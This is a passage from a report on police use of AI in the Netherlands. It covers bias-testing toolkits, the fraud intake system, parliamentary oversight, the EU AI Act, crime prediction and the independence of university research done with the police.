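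In Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms*, Robeer criticizes much explainable AI for showing correlations without showing why they exist. Suppose a model is trained to detect threats on messages in which threats are often in capitals. It flags "I'll DESTROY you!", and an explanation highlights "DESTROY". The model may be reacting to the capitals rather than the meaning, but the explanation would highlight the same word in either case.

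Robeer's "what-if machine" generates realistic variations of a text, changing one thing at a time, to see whether the model changes its conclusion. For the threat message, it could add "tomorrow", remove the exclamation mark or put the word in lower case. Robeer considers it a fault if the model then no longer flags the message. That seems right for these examples, but someone still has to decide which changes should matter, because adding "in chess" ought to change the answer.

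One message is not enough to show how a model behaves in general, so Robeer also developed Global Causal Analysis. According to Utrecht University, it shows in one graphical overview how different features affect a model's behaviour, including features that are relevant to the task and others that could point to unfairness.

Robeer combined such methods with existing ones in Explabox, a free toolkit for data scientists. *The Explabox* (2024) divides the work into four steps:

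- Explore: describe the data, for example how many texts have each label and how long they are.
- Examine: measure the model's performance and look up the texts it got wrong.
- Explain: show what influenced a single prediction, or find typical examples that summarise the model's behaviour.
- Expose: test how the model responds to changes such as typing errors or capitals, and compare its performance for different groups of people.

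The last step can turn the question about the threat message into a test on a whole dataset. One line of code puts every text in capitals and compares the model's performance before and after. To test for unfairness, developers can compare groups by, for example, gender or country of origin. If the data do not include this information, developers can write template sentences and vary the relevant words. The toolkit works with many types of model because it only needs to supply texts and read the results. The first full release handled only text, and support for images, audio and tables was planned for later.

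Police data scientists have used Explabox, but the 2024 paper does not report whether they found more bias with it than without it. The toolkit also relies on users to think of the right tests. It measures performance against the labels in the data, so if officers' bias affected those labels, a model could score equally well for every group and still reproduce the bias. Evelien van der Laan's doctorate on police datasets addresses this earlier source of bias.

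### From careful design to daily use

ALGOPOL researchers followed MONOcam, a police camera system that uses AI to detect drivers holding a phone. In *Values?*, Fest (2025) considers it a good example of design that takes public values into account. But ALGOPOL reports that considering these values during design was not enough to guarantee them once the system was in use. Data professionals at the police also told the researchers that public values were very important to them, but they did not always apply these values in their everyday choices, and ethical guidelines gave them only limited support.

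Openness may help even if individual users don't catch errors. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises two effects found by Nieuwenhuizen, who defended her thesis in September 2025. Transparency can increase trust directly, by telling people why an algorithm reached a result. It can also discipline organisations, which often improve their algorithms when they have to show them to others. This second effect gives citizens a better reason for trust than simply being given an explanation. But it requires giving outsiders enough information to judge a system, which the police have not always done. When Borg and Bex wrote about the web shop classifier in 2021, they had to use an altered version because the real system could not be published.

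## What is disputed about AI in Dutch policing and the universities' part in it?

In a December 2019 letter to parliament, Dutch justice minister Grapperhaus called AI a necessity for the police, not a luxury. He also wrote that where the consequences for citizens could be serious, AI would in principle only support officers, and that a human would always be involved in police decisions.

Grapperhaus presented the National Police Lab AI as a responsible way to develop such systems and used the intake system as his main example. That system's developers had built separate parts to read the text, apply the law and choose the next question, so that people could check each one.

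Parliament's justice committee sent back 82 questions, which appear with the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020). In a question about the intake system, the committee cited a consumer television programme and asked whether the police told more than half of fraud victims to hire a lawyer because theirs was a civil case. It also asked whether AI would not produce a "festival of errors squared" if people already judged these cases so badly.

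Grapperhaus, the minister, did not confirm or deny the figure of more than half. He replied that many people reported disputes that were not crimes, and that the system's advice was not binding. His reply makes the citizen the human in the loop, although citizens usually know less about fraud law than the people who wrote the system's rules.

The committee also asked about police staff, citing research showing that people under a heavy workload more often accept a computer's results uncritically. Grapperhaus agreed that officers must be able to reject a result and should not feel forced by work pressure to accept it. That would be good human control, but busy officers need time to exercise it. He also said that the lab was studying how AI affects staff.

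### Law and oversight

The most serious objection is that the law does not protect citizens well enough when the police analyse data about them. This objection is to police AI in general, and it applies to the lab only because the police develop some of their AI there.

In 2020 the minister, Grapperhaus, saw little need for special rules on police AI. He regarded AI as a technical aid for tasks that the police already had the legal power to carry out, so the usual laws applied, including the Police Data Act. He also thought the existing supervision was enough, by managers, the controller and internal auditors within the force, and by the Inspectorate of Justice and Security and the data protection authority outside it. He started from the principle that the police should be their own strictest critic. Committee members found this hard to believe and pointed to the police's handling of a 1998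 murder case in Arnhem. Grapperhaus answered that the phrase meant strict internal supervision, not that the police made no mistakes.

The answers also show that there was little supervision of AI at the time. The Inspectorate had about 100 full-time posts for its whole field and had never investigated AI. The controller's office and the auditors were still building their knowledge of it.

In June 2025 the police's own Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the chief of police, concluded that citizens' fundamental rights lacked sufficient protection because there was no adequate legal framework for data-driven police work, according to Security Management's *Adviesraad grondrechten burgers onvoldoende beschermd bij gebruik AI in politiewerk*. In its report, *Navigeren in niemandsland* ("Navigating no man's land"), the Board said the time for experiments without obligations was over. It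 asked for a commission to evaluate the Police Data Act and for openness about AI unless there was a reason for secrecy. It also warned that the police's data were not in order and that the force risked depending on private companies.

Police chief Janny Knol replied that the police recognised the seven urgent challenges in the report. Recognising them does not commit the police to any particular measure, and the police cannot change the law themselves.

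The data protection authority had raised similar concerns with the government in April 2024. It asked whether and when there would be a specific legal basis for analysing large amounts of personal data, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Reactie op uw informatie uitvraag m.b.t. het thema Vrijheid en Veiligheid* (2024). A decree in the Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, then asked a commission to examine rules for such analysis in criminal investigations. The commission's questions include who may analyse the data automatically, whether an independent authority must give permission, and how to improve supervision, if necessary during an investigation. The government has therefore accepted that the matter is open, a clear change from its position in 2020.

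The lab's researchers can hardly disagree with the Board, since AI4Intelligence is partly a study of the missing rules. Researching tools and rules at the same time is sensible, but the police should not put a tool into daily use just because it is finished before the rules.

The Netherlands has no single law on AI in criminal proceedings. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills that gap, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands* describes it as the main framework. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as a search for a missing person.

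Other police systems count as high-risk, including those that assess how reliable evidence is, or how likely someone is to reoffend or become a victim of crime. Their developers have to manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

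The intake system does not clearly fall into any of these groups, because it assesses an event that a citizen describes, not a person or the evidence. The lab's work on evidence for the courts is more likely to count as high-risk.

The Board advised the police to go further than the Act requires and state publicly that they have no ambition to predict the criminal behaviour of individuals, because it considered the risks too great. The police were already making similar predictions in 2020, when they used risk models to estimate whether people with a police record would turn violent or reoffend. The Act allows such models as long as they do not rely on profiling alone.

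### Predicting where crime will happen

For more than ten years, the police also used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when burglaries and robberies would happen. They stopped at the end of 2025, according to Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026). CAS mapped areas of raised risk so that the police could plan patrols. By 2020 it also covered pickpocketing, bicycle theft, vandalism, drug dealing and nuisance by young people, and regional units could add other categories if they had enough data. An analyst reviewed the results before the police used them.

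Minister Grapperhaus defended CAS in 2020 by saying that it made predictions about areas, never about people, and that it contained no AI. The second claim depends on his odd definition of AI as systems that behave intelligently and can to some extent learn and act by themselves. The intake system counted as AI under this definition even though people wrote its legal rules by hand, but CAS did not, even though it based its forecasts on patterns in past crime data.

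Such labels matter because the minister thought complex algorithms needed special policy more than simple ones did. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) later found that government organisations have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low-risk. The 70 organisations it investigated reported 433 systems, and the police reported the most, 23. Only 5% of the systems were in the Algorithm Register. The police have listed the intake system there.

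CAS was only about areas, as claimed, but that is not very reassuring, since people live in them. If officers patrol a neighbourhood more often, they will record more drug dealing and nuisance there, which can raise the next forecast. This is less of a problem with burglary, because victims usually report it whether or not the police are nearby. Grapperhaus said that developers could compensate for bias once they knew about it, but that depends on someone looking for it.

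It is also hard to tell whether such a system works. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative news outlet, has obtained documents about CAS that cover a test in Amsterdam. Counting the burglaries in the areas marked on the map is not enough for a convincing test, because burglaries cluster, and an experienced officer who marked last year's worst streets would also get many right. And if a patrol prevents a burglary that the system predicted, the forecast looks wrong. The best test would randomly choose some districts to use the system and compare crime there with crime in the others.

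The fraud intake system has an easier task than CAS because it deals with something that has already happened, and an analyst who reads the report can identify which fact or rule caused an error. The end of CAS is therefore not evidence against the intake system, and CAS was in use before the lab opened. The lab also has a model that predicts suspects' escape routes, but it concerns one suspect after a known crime, and if the police catch the suspect, they can check the route within hours.

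### Pressure to use more AI

Some members of parliament want the police to expand their use of AI faster, while critics want firmer rules. At a debate on the justice budget on 10 November 2026, Mathlouti and Struijs (2026) proposed in *Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen* that the government list the AI applications the police already use, report the time, capacity and better investigations gained from each, and plan how to extend the successful ones to the whole force. They described current use as limited.

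At the same debate, Coenradie (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Coenradie over onderzoeken of AI-toepassingen de administratieve lasten* that the government examine whether tools such as Pravos could reduce paperwork. Officers spend a lot of time writing official reports, and Coenradie wanted them to have more time on the street.

Both motions are about the police in general. A public list would also help critics, who struggle to find out what the police use. But Mathlouti and Struijs asked only about gains, and a count of gains can hide errors. If the intake system persuades 1,000 people not to file a report, the police save the same work whether those people had no case or were victims of fraud. The government would also need to report mistakes to show which applications are successful.

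The Advisory Board wanted the police to drop AI applications that undermine trust, but it also thought they made too little use of AI and saw opportunities to improve relations with citizens.

One candidate for wider use is Al Capone, a prototype for investigations into environmental crime. These cases can involve permits, subsidies, European rules and financial fraud at once, so detectives may overlook a legal route. The program processes an anonymised case file and searches legislation and court rulings from several legal angles. It is named after the American gangster who was finally convicted of tax evasion.

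A small group of detectives tried the AI, called "Al Capone", on real cases and judged hundreds of its suggestions. They considered almost two thirds relevant and found between two and nine new lines of investigation per case, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie zet AI ‘Al Capone’ in en vindt plots nieuwe sporen* (2026). Some of the detectives had been working on their case for more than a year.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the program's makers, and a new line of investigation may lead nowhere. The pilot also does not show how many new ideas an environmental lawyer would have had from the same files. The risk to citizens seems fairly small at this stage, because a detective has to follow up a suggestion before it affects anyone. A more serious concern is that detectives could investigate suspects further simply because the program found a law that might apply.

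The lab does not appear to have helped develop Al Capone. Nieuws.nl names the Dutch organisation KickstartAI and the national police as the developers, so the police now have ways to get new AI without the lab.

### Can the universities stay independent?

The objection most directly about the lab concerns its independence. In 2020 the justice committee asked how the government would protect the lab's scientific character. Grapperhaus answered that two scientific directors helped guard its standards, and pointed to the researchers' dual appointments. Those appointments are a weak safeguard because they are a large part of the reason to doubt the lab's independence.

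According to another answer, the police had agreed with the universities that they could decline to publish research if it gave unwanted insight into police tactics or could endanger state security. A further answer was that the lab's money came from temporary funds for digitalisation and cybercrime, and that the government would consider more permanent funding if the lab contributed to the police's goals.

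Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters could use details of how the police check web shops. But the same details may also show that a tool is unreliable, and the agreement lets the police decide which concern matters more. The lab has published weaknesses in its own methods, including cases that its fast stability check gets wrong, so the police evidently do not suppress everything unflattering. Outsiders cannot tell how often the police have used their right to withhold research, because unpublished studies leave no public trace.

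On 21 May 2026, randomly selected students and staff at the University of Amsterdam (UvA) discussed such problems at a forum, which UvA's *University Collaboration with the Defence and Police Sector* (2026) summarises. Many feared that researchers who depended on the sector's money would adapt their questions and results to please it. Others pointed out that all external funding carries this risk. Some doubted that the university should take part in research with data it could not publish, because nobody could then review the ethics of the work. Many also refused to contribute to knowledge that others could use for violence or human rights violations, though this worry was mainly about the military.

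A small group objected to collaboration. The majority thought avoiding it completely was neither desirable nor efficient, and some considered refusing to cooperate unethical. Supporters wanted strict conditions, such as clear agreements on openness and funding. Some preferred money from an independent body like the research council NWO, and some wanted the university to assess every collaboration rather than only in exceptional cases, as it does now.

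The summary does not mention the lab, but its conditions are useful for assessing it. The police's right to withhold publications would be hard to reconcile with the demand for openness. AI4Intelligence's funding is closer to what participants wanted, although the police pay part of its costs alongside NWO.

Bex sees close cooperation as part of the solution. In Utrecht University's *Floris Bex appointed Professor of Innovation in AI & Law*, Bex argues that organisations central to the rule of law, such as the police and the judiciary, should take responsibility for AI themselves, and that they can work with universities to help develop and regulate it on the basis of European values and fundamental rights. This is a good argument against buying systems that nobody in the force understands, and the Advisory Board's warning about private companies supports it. It is less convincing on who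 should judge the results, because the police and their partners would be assessing their own work.

Testerink, who built the first version of the intake system, says in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What Trust Looks Like When Everyone Is Watching* that the police need "critical friends". The piece is about a study of surveillance at climate protests on the A12 motorway in 2023, in which Erasmus researchers worked with both police and activists. Many activists believed that the police had AI surveillance systems that the force did not have. Testerink said that most requests for AI inside the force were for filtering and summarising, because colleagues wanted to see less data. People who believe they are watched may still change how they behave, so secrecy can do harm even when the police have little to hide.

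Testerink also said that the police limit researchers' access to protect operations and avoid miscommunication, and because openness takes time and leads to further questions. The last reason is understandable but not very good, since a critical friend is supposed to ask further questions.

Marc Schuilenburg, professor of digital surveillance at Erasmus, spent years criticising predictive policing from outside and concluded that criticism after the fact had little impact. Schuilenburg now tries to influence technology while others are still developing it, for instance through "ethics tables", where technicians discuss a design with ethicists, policymakers and people with relevant personal experience. In an interview with Erasmus School of Law, Schuilenburg acknowledged that a researcher who does this loses some academic distance.

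That trade may well be worthwhile, because a flaw is easier to correct in a design than in a system that thousands of people already use. But it works only if other researchers remain independent of the police. For the intake system, the lab's staff could keep improving the rules while researchers without a police contract reviewed the abandoned reports. The police would have to give these researchers access and staff time to answer their questions, and the researchers would need the right to publish their findings.
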